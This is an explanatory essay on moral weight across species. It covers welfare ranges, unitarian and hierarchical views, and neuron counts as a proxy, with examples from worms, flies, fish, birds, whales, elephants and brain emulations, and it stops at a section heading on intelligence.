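# Neuron counts and other proxies for moral weight, from worms to mammals and brain emulations

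## Moral weight and the four quantities behind it

Moral weight is how much a being's welfare counts compared with a human's, which is set at 1. The idea matters most to people deciding whether money or effort would do more good helping children, hens or shrimp. Nobody can measure moral weight directly, so researchers estimate it from traits they can measure, called proxies, such as the number of neurons in a brain. The question of moral weight also arises for computer models of brains, if any of them could feel.

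Suppose someone can spare either one mouse a burn or a thousand fruit flies a burn that is equally serious for a fly. If they choose out of concern for the animals, saving the mouse means treating a fly's burn as mattering less than a thousandth as much as the mouse's, while saving the flies means treating it as mattering more. They act on a ratio even if they have never thought about it. In *The Moral Weight Project Explained*, the research group Faunalytics similarly argues that a charity that splits its budget between broiler chickens, shrimp and people has already compared them, by habit or by what seems most shocking, even if it never writes a number down.

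The book *Weighing Animal Welfare*, edited by the philosopher Bob Fischer, acknowledges that there is no accepted method for doing this openly. *Welfare comparisons within and across species* traces the difficulty to two kinds of variation that the data cannot separate. If one animal squeals louder than another, it may be in more pain, or it may squeal louder at the same level of pain.

### What a being has at stake

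Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. Valence is the pleasant or unpleasant quality of such an experience. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species* gives the example of a coffee mug, which a person can damage but cannot wrong. Many philosophers link moral status to sentience. The strict version of this view, which *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View* (2025) calls sentientism, gives moral status to all sentient individuals and nothing else. Others think agency, the capacity to have desires and plans, might be enough for moral status without sentience.

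A being's welfare range is the difference between the best and the worst welfare it can have at one time. Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table* suggests that a pig's range might run from full health on a farm sanctuary down to a botched slaughter. Multiplying the range by lifespan gives capacity for welfare. An animal with half the human range and a 10-year life has one sixteenth the capacity of a human who lives 80 years. But most practical decisions concern a fixed period of suffering, so they depend on the range and not on lifespan. An animal with a wide range might still spend nearly all its time close to the middle of it.

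A welfare range depends on what welfare is. Hedonism is the view that welfare consists only of pleasant and unpleasant experience. Rival theories count satisfied desires, or goods such as knowledge, friendship and freedom, some of which a frog probably can't have. Hedonism therefore tends to narrow the gap between humans and other animals, though perhaps by less than one would expect. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that has published welfare ranges for eleven farmed species, thinks that giving up hedonism might cut its animal figures by about two thirds but not by much more, because pleasure and pain also matter a good deal in most rival theories.

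Rethink Priorities' *An Introduction to the Moral Weight Project* uses invented numbers to show how welfare ranges can be used to compare gains across species. In its example, the human range is 100 units and a hen's is 10, from −5 to 5. A hen in a conventional cage is halfway down to her worst state, at −2.5, and in an aviary she is a quarter of the way down, at −1.25, so moving her gains 1.25 units. To value a year of healthy human life, the example uses the standard measure from health economics, which allows no human state worse than death. The human range therefore runs from 0 to 100, a healthy year is worth 100 units, and a year of the hen's improvement is worth 0.0125 of a healthy human year. When Rethink Priorities later reworked the example, it let the human range run from −50 to 50. A healthy year was then worth 50 units, and the value of the same improvement doubled to 0.025 because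 the human zero had moved.

### Whether equal welfare counts equally

The hen calculation also assumes unitarianism, the view that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. Unitarians can still favour a human over a mouse when the human has more welfare at stake. Peter Singer, the best-known unitarian, argues that a person dying of cancer is likely to suffer more than a mouse with cancer, because the person anticipates, remembers and understands more. Rethink Priorities compares welfare to water and animals to buckets of different sizes, with a litre counting the same in every bucket.

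Hierarchicalism denies this. In the version that the philosopher Shelly Kagan defends in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, moral status comes in degrees, and a unit of welfare is worth more in a being of higher status. He reasons that the features that make a being matter at all, such as its psychological capacities, come in degrees, and that a being with more of them should count for more unless something special intervenes. Kagan expects a workable morality to recognise only about half a dozen levels, since people could not reliably sort animals into more. His tentative sketch puts great apes, dolphins and squid just below persons, and insects and spiders at the bottom. He does not intend this to excuse factory farming, which he regards as a moral horror.

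One argument for hierarchy comes from fairness. Suppose a mouse's welfare can reach 10 on some scale and a human's 100, and that a particular mouse is at 9 and a particular human at 10. Many people think that a benefit matters more when it goes to whoever is worse off. Combined with unitarianism, this principle implies that we should help the mouse, which is thriving, before the human, whose life is going terribly. Kagan finds this impossible to believe and adjusts for status to avoid it. A unitarian has to accept this result or give up the principle about the worse off.

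Kagan also appeals to the direct intuition that a human's toothache matters more than a mouse's equally painful one. Lloyd (2021), in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, points out that a toothache also stops a human from working, thinking and enjoying friends, so it reduces the human's welfare by more than the pain alone does. He instead imagines a person strolling along with nothing in mind and a dog each stubbing a toe. Their pain is equal, unexpected, brief and immediately forgotten. Lloyd sees no reason to give the person's pain priority. Readers who disagree may do so because people find it easier to imagine being another person than being a dog.

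The main objection to hierarchy concerns humans whose cognitive impairments are so severe that their capacities resemble those of a dog or a cow. If status depends on actual capacities, these people have a much lower status than other humans, which most of us find unacceptable. If status depends on something else, such as membership of a species whose typical members are clever, then it rests on a fact about other individuals, and it is hard to see why that should affect how much this individual's pain matters. Kagan responds by appealing to "modal personhood", the fact that an impaired human could have been a person in the full sense, which raises her status above that of an animal with the same abilities. Lloyd replies that what someone might have been is also remote from what she is. Kagan grants that on his view severely impaired humans still count for somewhat less, and he accepts this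 because he finds the alternatives worse. The objection is therefore strongest against hierarchicalists who are unwilling to accept that conclusion.

### The calculation

For a unitarian hedonist, four quantities fix how much a being's experience can be expected to count during one second of clock time:

expected weight per second = probability of sentience × welfare range × subjective rate × number of subjects

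All four quantities equal 1 for a typical human. On the usual hedonist account, the value of an experience is its intensity multiplied by its duration. The welfare range gives the intensity relative to a human's, assuming the being is sentient. The subjective rate, which is how much experience a being has per second of clock time, gives the duration. If a fly experiences twice as much in one second as a human does, a second of pain is twice as long for the fly. The number of subjects allows for the possibility that one brain contains several conscious parts, each with its own experiences, whose welfare would add up. A being that feels nothing has no welfare, so multiplying by the probability of sentience gives the expected value.

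We can now apply the formula to the mouse and the flies, using made-up numbers and assuming that the burn takes up the same share of each animal's range.

| | Probability of sentience | Welfare range | Subjective rate | Subjects | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mouse | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Fruit fly | 0.1 | 0.01 | 2 | 1 | 0.002 |

A thousand flies come to 2, about eleven times the mouse's total, and 90 flies would equal the mouse. But if a fly's welfare range is 0.0005 instead of 0.01, the thousand flies come to 0.1, which is less than the mouse. Nobody can yet exclude either figure, so researchers put much effort into finding proxies for the range. A hierarchicalist would add a fifth factor for status. If that factor is 0.5 for the mouse and 0.1 for a fly, the flies' elevenfold advantage in the table shrinks to a little over twofold.

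Rethink Priorities combines the first three quantities in its published estimates. It handles the number of subjects separately, having found the case for extra subjects unconvincing.

Some philosophers deny that such quantities can be multiplied at all. One view, associated with Christine Korsgaard, identifies welfare with the flourishing of a particular form of life. On that view, as Fischer and Sebo (2023) note in *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons*, welfare may be incomparable across forms of life, which would leave no number to enter for the fly's range. Another doubt is whether many small stakes can add up to outweigh a large one. Most people would save one human life before curing any number of mild headaches, which may suggest that no number of flies could outweigh a human. Lohmar (2025), in *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species*, tests that inference by imagining a species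 whose welfare range far exceeds ours. The same reasoning would imply that no number of human lives could outweigh one of theirs, which he takes to be plainly wrong. His reply makes it hard to dismiss the flies just because each has little to lose, though it does not prove that simple multiplication is the right way to add up the stakes.

### Neurons

The oldest and simplest proxy for several of these quantities is the size of the nervous system. A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and passes signals on, usually by firing brief electrical pulses. A synapse is a junction where one neuron influences another, typically by releasing a chemical. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. The counts below are rounded. Biologists still disagree about some of them and about which neurons should count.

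| Animal | Neurons | Human count as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long (whole nervous system) | 302 | about 285 million |
| Fruit fly, adult (brain) | about 139,000 | about 620,000 |
| Honeybee (brain) | about 1 million | about 86,000 |
| Mouse (brain) | about 71 million | about 1,200 |
| Chicken (brain) | about 220 million | about 390 |
| Human (brain) | about 86 billion | 1 |

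A thousand flies have about 139 million neurons in total, nearly twice as many as a mouse. If moral weight rose in proportion to neuron count, about 511 flies would have the same weight as one mouse, and a thousand would outweigh it. The flies would outweigh the mouse by even more if weight grew more slowly than neuron count, but the mouse could outweigh the flies if weight grew faster. The table can't be used to decide which of these rules is right, and it contains nothing about sentience, speed of experience or how the cells are connected. Fischer and Sebo judge simple proxies of this kind unreliable for many purposes, but concede that more complicated ones raise their own disagreements.

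### Simulations and emulations

A simulation is any computer model of a brain, however crude. An emulation is a model meant to reproduce everything relevant to how that brain works. For example, a programmer can take the roundworm's connectome, represent each of the worm's 302 neurons as a point that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, and run the model on a laptop. This simulation has the right number of neurons, but it leaves out features such as the shapes of the cells and the chemicals that drift between them. Whether it is also an emulation depends on whether those features affect what the worm does and what it feels, if it feels anything. People who disagree about what produces sentience will therefore disagree about which features are relevant and which models count as emulations.

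Fischer and Sebo imagine a firefighter who can save either a biological ant in a burning house or a virtual human in a burning virtual house. She could toss a coin or go by cognitive complexity and length of life, and they ask whether such proxies are reliable enough to help her. Animals share cells and an evolutionary history, which help justify treating similar traits as signs of similar experience, but a program has neither. An emulation copied from a real brain has some of this common ground, because its design derives from an evolved animal whose neurons can be counted. It might still differ from the original in every term of the product. For example, its sentience is more doubtful, and a faster computer would give it more experience in each second.

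## Which neurons to count

An African elephant has three times as many neurons as a human in its whole brain, but only a third as many in its cerebral cortex, the outer layer of a mammal's brain. Anyone who uses neuron counts as a proxy for moral weight therefore has to decide which neurons to include. They also need to know how far to trust the counts, because different methods give different totals for the same species.

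### Methods of counting

Many whole-brain neuron counts for vertebrates come from the isotropic fractionator, a method that the neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced in 2005. Researchers grind brain tissue in a detergent that dissolves the cells but leaves their nuclei intact. They stain the nuclei with a fluorescent dye, shake the liquid to spread them evenly, count those in a few tiny samples and scale the count up to the full volume. Each cell has one nucleus, so this gives the number of cells. An antibody that binds to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons, then shows what fraction of the cells are neurons. Some types of neuron lack NeuN, but according to *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, they are too few to affect totals for the main parts of a mammal's brain.

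In stereology, the older approach, researchers slice the brain instead of grinding it, count cells in small samples spread through the slices, and scale up the count. The estimate will be wrong if the samples are unrepresentative or if the same cell is counted in two neighbouring slices. The fractionator avoids both problems, but grinding can burst some nuclei and lower the count. The two methods can agree when done carefully, as *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number* found in the visual cortex of one chimpanzee.

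The most direct way to count neurons is to reconstruct a connectome. Researchers photograph thousands of very thin slices of the nervous system with an electron microscope, use software to trace every cell from slice to slice, and correct the errors by hand. This takes so much work that complete connectomes exist only for very small animals, often from only one or a few individuals.

The fruit fly shows how much the choice of method can matter. Godfrey and colleagues (2021) used the fractionator to estimate that a fly's brain has about 92,500 neurons. FlyWire, a consortium that reconstructed the brain of one adult female, found about 139,000, or about 50% more. If moral weight is proportional to neuron count, one mouse equals 511 flies by the higher figure and about 768 by the lower, so a thousand flies would outweigh the mouse either way.

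### The human figure

The usual figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain comes from the brains of four men aged 50 to 71. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculates that with so small a sample, the average for men could be anywhere between about 73 and 99 billion. Lent's laboratory later used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84 and found an average of 67 billion, which gives a range of 61 to 73 billion. The women were older and their brains were lighter, but Goriely does not think either fact clearly explains the gap. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the usual figure against criticisms of the sample size and the method.

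This dispute makes no difference to comparisons between animals, because a change in the human figure multiplies every animal's weight by the same factor. It matters somewhat for comparisons with people. A chicken's 220 million neurons are 1/277 of the human count if humans have 61 billion neurons, and 1/450 if they have 99 billion.

### Farmed fish

Neuron counts for farmed fish are much less reliable. Biologists have mostly studied small laboratory species, and people estimating moral weights have often applied those counts to much larger fish. One public calculator gave a three-kilogram salmon 10 million neurons, which is the count for a zebrafish weighing less than a gram.

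*Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes* (Estienne, Simion and colleagues, 2024) reports brain cell counts for eleven fish species. Zebrafish had about 9 million cells of all kinds, so 10 million neurons may be too many even for that species. Brown trout, relatives of salmon, had about 101 million cells at an average body weight of 177 grams. Nobody knows exactly how many of those were neurons, but if the share was one third, as in tilapia, the trout had about 34 million, more than three times the 10 million borrowed for a salmon seventeen times as heavy.

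A fish species may not have a typical neuron count. Teles, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Fish Have Larger Brains With More Neurons*, raised young tilapia from the same few clutches in tanks holding 15, 30, 60 or 120 fish. They examined 80 of the fish at five or twelve months old and found between 0.58 million and 16.4 million neurons per fish, a 28-fold range. Fish from less crowded tanks grew larger and had more neurons, but within a tank, larger fish generally did not have more neurons. The heaviest fish weighed only 34 grams, so the study provides little evidence about tilapia of the size people eat. For now, any neuron-based weight for a large farmed fish is a guess that could easily be several times too high or too low.

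### Brain mass and encephalization quotient

Brain mass is a poor guide to neuron count because neurons differ in size and spacing, though weighing a brain is much easier than counting its cells. According to *Of mice and men*, a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex contains about 137,600 neurons in a mouse and 25,700 in a human. Comparing the two by volume would understate the mouse's neuron count relative to the human's more than fivefold. Olkowicz and colleagues (2016) found that parrots and songbirds have, on average, about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass.

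Brain mass is an unreliable guide to neuron count within a species too. The lightest of the five women's brains weighed 1,014 grams and had 72 billion neurons, while the heaviest weighed 1,403 grams and had 63 billion. In *Deficiency of vital organic nutrients in ecosystems limits brain development and fitness*, Závorka, Höjesjö and colleagues (2026) divided the brains of 109 young brown trout into four parts and counted the neurons in each. Mass significantly predicted the number of neurons in only one part.

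The encephalization quotient is meant to correct for body size. It divides an animal's brain mass by the usual brain mass for an animal of its size, on the theory that big bodies need extra brain tissue for routine control. Humans score 7 or 8, whales and dolphins around 3, and African elephants 1.3, about the same as a camel or a squirrel. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, point out that the elephant's score does not fit what elephants can do. Capuchin monkeys also score higher than great apes, even though great apes behave more flexibly.

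Another flaw of the quotient as a stand-in for moral weight is that an animal's score falls when the animal gets fatter, even if its brain stays the same. The quotient can also fail completely to reflect the number of neurons. In the tilapia experiment, two-gram fish that had grown quickly had brains twice as heavy as those of two-gram fish that had grown slowly, but a similar number of neurons.

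### The whole nervous system or only the brain

If neurons matter because they produce experience, we might start by counting all of them. In humans, including neurons outside the brain makes little difference, since the gut contains perhaps a few hundred million, less than 1% of the brain's total. A roundworm has no sharp boundary between a brain and the rest of its nervous system, so we can hardly count its brain neurons separately.

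The octopus is the difficult case because most of its neurons are in its arms. The usual estimate, which goes back to the zoologist J. Z. Young in 1963, is about 500 million neurons, with roughly 350 million in the arms. The total is more than twice the number in a chicken's brain, but without the arms it falls to about 150 million, or two thirds of the chicken's number. Excluding the arms because they are outside the head seems arbitrary, since they do much of their own sensing and control. But unless the arms have experiences of their own, which is a separate question, most of that processing may be no more conscious than the reflexes in a human spinal cord.

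### The cortex and its counterparts

Counting every neuron in the brain gives most of the weight to the cerebellum, a structure at the back that helps coordinate movement and holds about 69 billion of the 86 billion neurons in a typical human brain. People with severe damage to it move clumsily but remain conscious, so many researchers doubt that it adds much to experience. But it also exchanges signals with the parts of the cortex involved in planning and contributes to some kinds of thinking, so excluding it is reasonable but not obviously right.

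An elephant ranks above a human if all neurons are counted, but below if only cortical neurons are. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of one adult male elephant. The cerebellum contained 97.5% of them, possibly because it handles signals from the trunk or the very low sounds that elephants use to communicate. The elephant's cortex weighed more than twice as much as a human's but had only 5.6 billion neurons, compared with about 16 billion in a human.

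Counting only cortical neurons, rather than all the neurons in the brain, barely changes the human-to-mouse ratio. The whole-brain ratio is about 1,210 to 1. Herculano-Houzel's laboratory estimated in 2006 that the mouse cortex has about 14 million neurons. Dividing the human cortex's 16.3 billion by that number gives about 1,160 to 1. The two ratios are close because the cortex has about a fifth of the brain's neurons in both species. Uncertainty about the human cortex affects the ratio more than the choice between cortex and whole brain. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion cortical neurons, which would put the cortical ratio between about 730 and 1,500 to 1.

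For whales, researchers disagree about the cortical counts themselves. One stereological study estimated that a pilot whale's cortex has more than 37 billion neurons, over twice the human number. If moral weight were proportional to the number of cortical neurons, a pilot whale would count for more than two people by this estimate. Herculano-Houzel's group suspected that the study had sampled too little tissue. They predicted only about 3 billion neurons, based on the brains of hoofed mammals, which are close relatives of whales.

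To check, Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, used a species for which stereology had given 12.8 billion cortical neurons. They divided the cortex of one half of a minke whale's brain into 148 blocks, counted the neurons in each with the fractionator and doubled the total. They got 3.2 billion, close to what they expected for a mammal of that kind with a cortex of that size. This makes the pilot whale figure look far too high, but it is evidence from a single animal of another species. Herculano-Houzel, a co-author, has long argued that the number of cortical neurons best predicts a species' cognitive abilities, and a whale with twice the human number would be an awkward exception. A fractionator count of a pilot whale by another laboratory would be more convincing.

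Birds lack the layered cortex of mammals, but they have a counterpart in the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. Neurons are packed into it so densely that, in Olkowicz and colleagues' counts, a blue-and-yellow macaw had about 1.9 billion there, while a macaque monkey had about 1.7 billion despite its much larger brain. Counting only neurons in a true cortex would give the macaw zero, which is hard to defend when parrots can solve many of the same problems as monkeys.

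Fish also have a pallium, but it may not be the only part of their brain that performs the functions of a cortex. Estienne and colleagues studied wrasses, some of which crack open shellfish by striking them against rocks. The wrasses had a notably thick bundle of fibres between the pallium and the inferior lobe, a structure lower in the brain that mammals and birds do not have. Their forebrains did not contain a significantly larger share of the brain's cells than those of other fish. A count restricted to the pallium might therefore leave out neurons that matter.

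The choice of counterpart is even less clear for insects. One candidate is the mushroom bodies, a pair of structures important for learning. A fruit fly has about 2,000 of their main type of neuron on each side of its brain, and a honeybee has about 170,000. The bee therefore has about 85 times as many of these neurons as the fly, but only seven times as many neurons in its whole brain. A roundworm has no comparable structure. If we give it a weight of zero for that reason, we assume that experience requires such a structure, which is disputed.

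Researchers who favour counting cortical neurons often do so because they think these neurons explain intelligence, but the evidence for that is mixed. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* argues that even among primates, it is unclear how much the number of neurons in the forebrain or the whole brain contributes to cognitive performance. Even if cortical neurons did explain intelligence, they would not necessarily explain how much an animal can suffer.

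### Circuits for valence

If moral weight depends on valence (how good or bad experiences feel), the relevant neurons may be only those that produce it. A person looking at a grey wall has many active neurons but may feel neither good nor bad. In *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight*, Shriver suggests counting neurons in the regions responsible for pleasure and pain, or in those that put different pleasures and pains on a common scale. Nobody knows exactly which regions those are. Shriver considers it potentially dubious to get around this by assuming that the regions scale with the whole brain.

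Existing counts support that doubt. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp argued that basic emotions arise in deep brain structures that all mammals share. We can roughly test what his view implies by counting the neurons outside the cortex and cerebellum. That count includes the brainstem and the striatum, which is involved in reward, but also many neurons that have nothing to do with feeling. The mouse has about 15 million neurons there, and the human and the elephant have about 700 million each. In the table below, the human count is set to 1 in every column.

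| | Whole brain | Cortex | Everything else except the cerebellum |
|---|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 3.0 | 0.34 | about 1 |
| Minke whale | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Mouse | 1/1,210 | 1/1,160 | about 1/47 |

The mouse's share in the last column is about 25 times its share in the other two, so whole-brain and cortical counts can agree even when a count of other neurons gives a very different answer. Someone who thinks that valence arises in these deep structures, and that moral weight is proportional to neuron count, should value mice far more than the usual counts suggest. Counting a narrower set could change the results again. The amygdala, which is involved in fear and other emotions, has about 28 million neurons in the elephant and 4 million in the minke whale, a ratio of nearly 7 to 1, while their cortical counts differ by less than 2 to 1.

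### Counts and people's intuitions

Another way to choose a set of neurons is to see which count best matches the value people already place on animals. The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander tried this in 2019 with cortical neurons, using a survey of about 50 people, and reported a close match. A reader then ran a larger survey on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and got very different results, so Alexander partly retracted the claim. David Moss of Rethink Priorities later explained some of the discrepancy between the two surveys.

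Even a result that held up would be weak evidence. People may value cows above chickens because cows are large, are mammals, or seem clever, and all these traits tend to go with having more cortical neurons. The counts were also uncertain, since, as Shriver notes, Alexander's figure for cows came from other ruminants of about the same size.

Alexander later used the comparison to argue that people who eat meat should choose beef over chicken. He estimated that a cow has six times as many cortical neurons as a chicken and that most people value a cow about ten times as much. A cow provides about 405,000 calories and a chicken about 3,000, so one cow replaces 135 chickens. If each animal suffers to the same degree relative to its capacity and for the same length of time, chicken is the worse choice unless a cow counts for more than 135 chickens, which is far above either estimate.

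## Arguments that more neurons mean more moral weight

Alexander's comparison of cows and chickens assumes that an animal with more neurons matters more, which even perfect neuron counts would not establish. Shriver reviewed the question for Rethink Priorities and found so few explicit arguments in print that he had to reconstruct several himself.

### Who has proposed the proxy

The philosopher Mark Budolfson and the economist Dean Spears want governments to include animals when they weigh the costs and benefits of a policy. In their 2020 handbook chapter, *Quantifying Animal Well-Being and Overcoming the Challenge of Interspecies Comparisons*, they blame the exclusion of animals partly on prejudice and partly on the lack of a good method for putting animal and human well-being on one scale. They suggest using neuron counts as a proxy for how much well-being a species is capable of, and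 compare this to economists' use of consumption as a proxy for human well-being. Consumption doesn't measure happiness exactly, but economists think it tracks happiness well enough to be useful for large populations.

The philosopher William MacAskill used neuron count as a "rough proxy" for moral weight in his book *What We Owe the Future*. Reason's *Counting Neurons and the Moral Standing of People vs. Animals* (2022) reports that, by his figures, humans outweigh all farmed animals by thirty to one. The 25 billion chickens alive at any one time, at 200 million neurons each, have less than 1% of the neurons of 8 billion people. But the same rule gives wild fish 17 times the weight of humanity. In a draft of the book, MacAskill said he was unsure whether the rule gave human experience too much weight or too little.

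Alexander was similarly cautious. When he compared beef with chicken, he thought it hard to tell whether cows are more conscious than chickens. Brian Tomasik, an essayist who writes about animal suffering, is undecided between weighting brains by size and weighting them equally. None of these writers claims that neurons directly determine moral weight.

The proxy works as a multiplier on welfare. Shriver imagines a choice between raising the welfare of ten people by two points each and doing the same for 5,000 chickens. A human has about 390 times as many neurons as a chicken, so each chicken's gain counts for 1/390 as much. Shriver puts the chickens' total at 12.8 points against the people's 20 and prefers the people. But the chickens gain 10,000 points before weighting, and 10,000 divided by 390 is 25.6, so the rule favours the chickens. The two options would be equal at 3,900 chickens.

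### Agreement with intuition

Most people would rank a human highest in moral weight, followed by a chimpanzee, a dog, a chicken and a fly. Ranking them by neuron count gives the same order. If neuron counts match our judgments about familiar animals, perhaps we can trust them for an animal like the mink, whose moral weight few people have a view on.

Neuron counts match people's intuitions about moral value less closely than Alexander's survey first suggested. In *Cortical Neuron Number Matches Intuitive Perceptions Of Moral Value Across Animals* (2019), he calculated that 160,000 lobsters have as many neurons as one human cortex, but his respondents thought 4,000 lobsters were worth as much as one person. In Rethink Priorities' *Perceived Moral Value of Animals and Cortical Neuron Count*, David Moss and Willem Sleegers asked 526 people on Mechanical Turk similar questions. The median answer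 was 1,000 for both lobsters and chickens, even though Alexander's neuron figures for the two animals differ 500-fold.

Respondents also disagreed widely about the values behind those medians. Depending on the species, between 14% and 33% thought one animal was worth as much as one human, while between 18% and 32% thought no number of animals could be worth as much. When Moss and Sleegers excluded people who refused to give a number, the median for chickens fell from 1,000 to 50. When they replaced the medians with ranks from 1 to 6, the correlation with neuron counts remained just as high. The surveys therefore suggest that people rank these animals roughly in order of neuron count, but they are poor evidence about how much more one animal matters than another. Alexander accepted in *Update To Partial Retraction Of Animal Value And Neuron Number* that it was unclear how much to conclude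 from them.

Shriver's main objection is that our intuitions may favour animals that resemble us. He points out that ranking animals by cuteness would also put chimpanzees above pigs, pigs above chickens and chickens above shrimp, and nobody thinks cuteness determines how much an animal matters. He doesn't claim that every intuition about animals is that unreliable. But if our intuitions are reliable enough to justify using neuron counts, we could take moral weights directly from them, and we would need the counts only for animals like the mink.

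### Neurons that each add a share

Panpsychists believe that consciousness exists throughout nature, and some others believe that all information processing involves a little experience. On either view, a single neuron might have a tiny moral weight, and a brain's weight might be the sum of its neurons' weights. Few people hold these views, but someone who gave them a one-in-ten chance of being true might still think they should affect comparisons between humans and flies.

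Shriver thinks this argument fails even if we treat it as only a small possibility. He asks us to imagine moving a neuron that passes on signals about tissue damage into a circuit that produces pleasure. The neuron would still collect inputs and fire when they reach a threshold, exactly as before. It could do the same in a circuit that produces no feeling. Nothing about the neuron itself makes its contribution bad instead of good or neutral, so adding one should not change the expected value of the whole. The same goes for any group of neurons that could work equally well in all three kinds of circuit, though Shriver doesn't know how large such a group can be.

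This is a good reply to the idea that individual neurons suffer. It is a weaker reply to the idea that each neuron strengthens whatever the whole brain is feeling, because a neuron that could contribute to either pain or pleasure might widen the welfare range at both ends.

### Neurons that add capacity to the whole brain

To test that second idea, Shriver describes a small network in which some neurons receive inputs and another produces the output. He then replaces one direct connection with a chain of five extra neurons, each of which always fires when the one before it fires. The network grows from eight neurons to thirteen, an increase of 62.5%, but every input still leads to the same output, apart from a slight delay. If each neuron adds capacity, the second network could have 62.5% more moral weight, although nobody could observe any difference in what it does. Shriver finds this implausible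 and says it would make the theory essentially untestable.

This would not trouble someone who believes that a being can have experiences it cannot report, since such experiences could differ without any difference in behaviour. Shriver suspects that some people who talk about neuron counts, perhaps including Tomasik, have such experiences in mind. He doesn't think Budolfson and Spears or MacAskill explicitly assume that they exist.

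A more common reply is that real brains don't contain such chains. Neurons use a lot of energy, so evolution tends to remove useless ones, and a developing brain prunes many redundant cells and connections. If most of the surviving neurons are useful, a brain with more of them can probably do more. Shriver accepts that this gives the argument some support. A proxy only has to be accurate for typical brains, so an artificial counterexample can't refute it.

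But pruning would make neuron counts comparable across species only if it were equally strict in all of them. Tomasik suspects that it isn't, because a bee has to fit everything into a tiny, light brain, while a human brain can be bulkier. If so, each neuron does more in a bee than in a human, and a simple count gives the bee too little weight.

Shriver also doubts that the amount of pain depends on the number of neurons that process it. One input may guarantee that a neuron fires, another may raise the chance by only 10%, and an inhibitory input lowers it. An animal's flinch could therefore depend on ten neurons or on ten thousand. Natural selection favours animals that flinch hard when an injury is serious, and many different arrangements of neurons can produce that response. More neurons allow subtler responses, such as ignoring a wound while escaping from a predator, but this doesn't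 show that the wound hurts more.

### Evidence from human brains

People can report how much something hurts, so researchers can check whether those with more brain tissue in the relevant areas feel more pain. Shriver cites some results that fit this idea. Erpelding and colleagues (2012) found that people's sensitivity to painful heat and cold correlated with the thickness of the primary somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. In another study, 20-minute sessions of painful stimulation over eight days increased grey matter volume in several areas.

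By contrast, researchers most often find that people with chronic pain have less grey matter in areas associated with pain. For example, Davis and colleagues (2008) found a thinner cortex in people with irritable bowel syndrome. Shriver concludes that there is no general relationship between the volume of these areas and the intensity of feeling.

These studies don't test the neuron argument directly, because none of them counted neurons. Adults grow few if any new neurons in the cortex, so an increase in volume over eight days almost certainly has some other cause. The loss of tissue in chronic pain might result from the pain itself, treatment or inactivity.

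Brain activity is a little more informative. When a person rates a pain as more unpleasant, certain brain areas are usually more active. But two people who both rate their pain 8 out of 10 can show very different brain activity, so researchers can't rank people's pain by how active those areas are.

Wager and colleagues (2013) trained a computer program to detect acute physical pain from a pattern of activity across the whole brain, which it did with over 90% accuracy. The program needed areas where activity fell during pain as well as areas where it rose, so adding up all the active neurons would be a worse guide to pain than the pattern. But scanners measure the flow of oxygenated blood through tiny blocks of tissue, each containing many neurons. As Shriver concedes, they could miss a small group of cells whose activity does rise in step with pain.

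Human studies are also limited evidence about other species. Healthy adults differ only modestly in their number of neurons, while a human has about 1,200 times as many as a mouse. A relationship too weak to detect among people could still matter across that range. So the evidence doesn't support the claim that more neurons make pain stronger, but it doesn't rule the claim out when comparing mice with humans.

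### Brain size and the proportion of active neurons

Tomasik gives several reasons to think that brain size matters. One, which he credits to Robert Wiblin, compares an ordinary mouse with an enhanced mouse whose brain has all the same machinery plus a lot more. The enhanced mouse can do everything the ordinary one can and more, so perhaps the additions should count for something. Shriver's chain of five neurons shows why this argument depends on what the additions do. Extra machinery for calculating distances might improve the mouse's jumping without affecting how much pain it feels.

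Another reason is that larger brains carry out more operations at once. Tomasik notes that the "hedonic hotspots" involved in pleasure take up about a cubic centimetre in humans and a cubic millimetre in rodents. This thousandfold difference in volume is close to the difference in total neurons. It is one of the few pieces of evidence about tissue directly involved in valence, but it does not show whether a larger hotspot produces more pleasure.

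On the other side, Tomasik suggests that the proportion of neurons active during pain may matter more than the number. He imagines a man exercising to music whose brain generates 500 signals of enjoyment and 50 of pain from his knee, which he barely notices. A snail moving towards a mate has 5 signals of enjoyment when an experimenter gives it a shock that produces 50 of pain, and it recoils at once. The two pains are equal by number of signals, but pain makes up about 9% of the man's signals and 91% of the snail's, so the snail's pain is ten times worse by proportion.

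Taken further, this reasoning can support giving all sentient animals the same welfare range. Shriver discusses an argument by the philosopher Tatjana Višak, who suggests that good and bad experiences represent how much an animal's current state helps or threatens its fitness, compared with its other options. A beetle facing death has as much fitness at stake as a human facing death, so its worst experience might be just as bad. Shriver thinks any scheme based on neuron counts should give this view some probability.

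Tomasik sees a problem with relying on proportions alone. Many computer processors contain a branch predictor, a small circuit that guesses which instructions a program will run next. If we treat a correct guess as its goal, a wrong guess is the worst thing that can happen to it. Few people would equate that with a zebra being torn apart. A defender can answer that branch predictors are almost certainly not sentient, and that this low probability already accounts for the difference, but processors make so many wrong guesses that even a minuscule probability of sentience could give them a large total weight. Tomasik therefore gives some weight to both size and equality.

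### Intelligence

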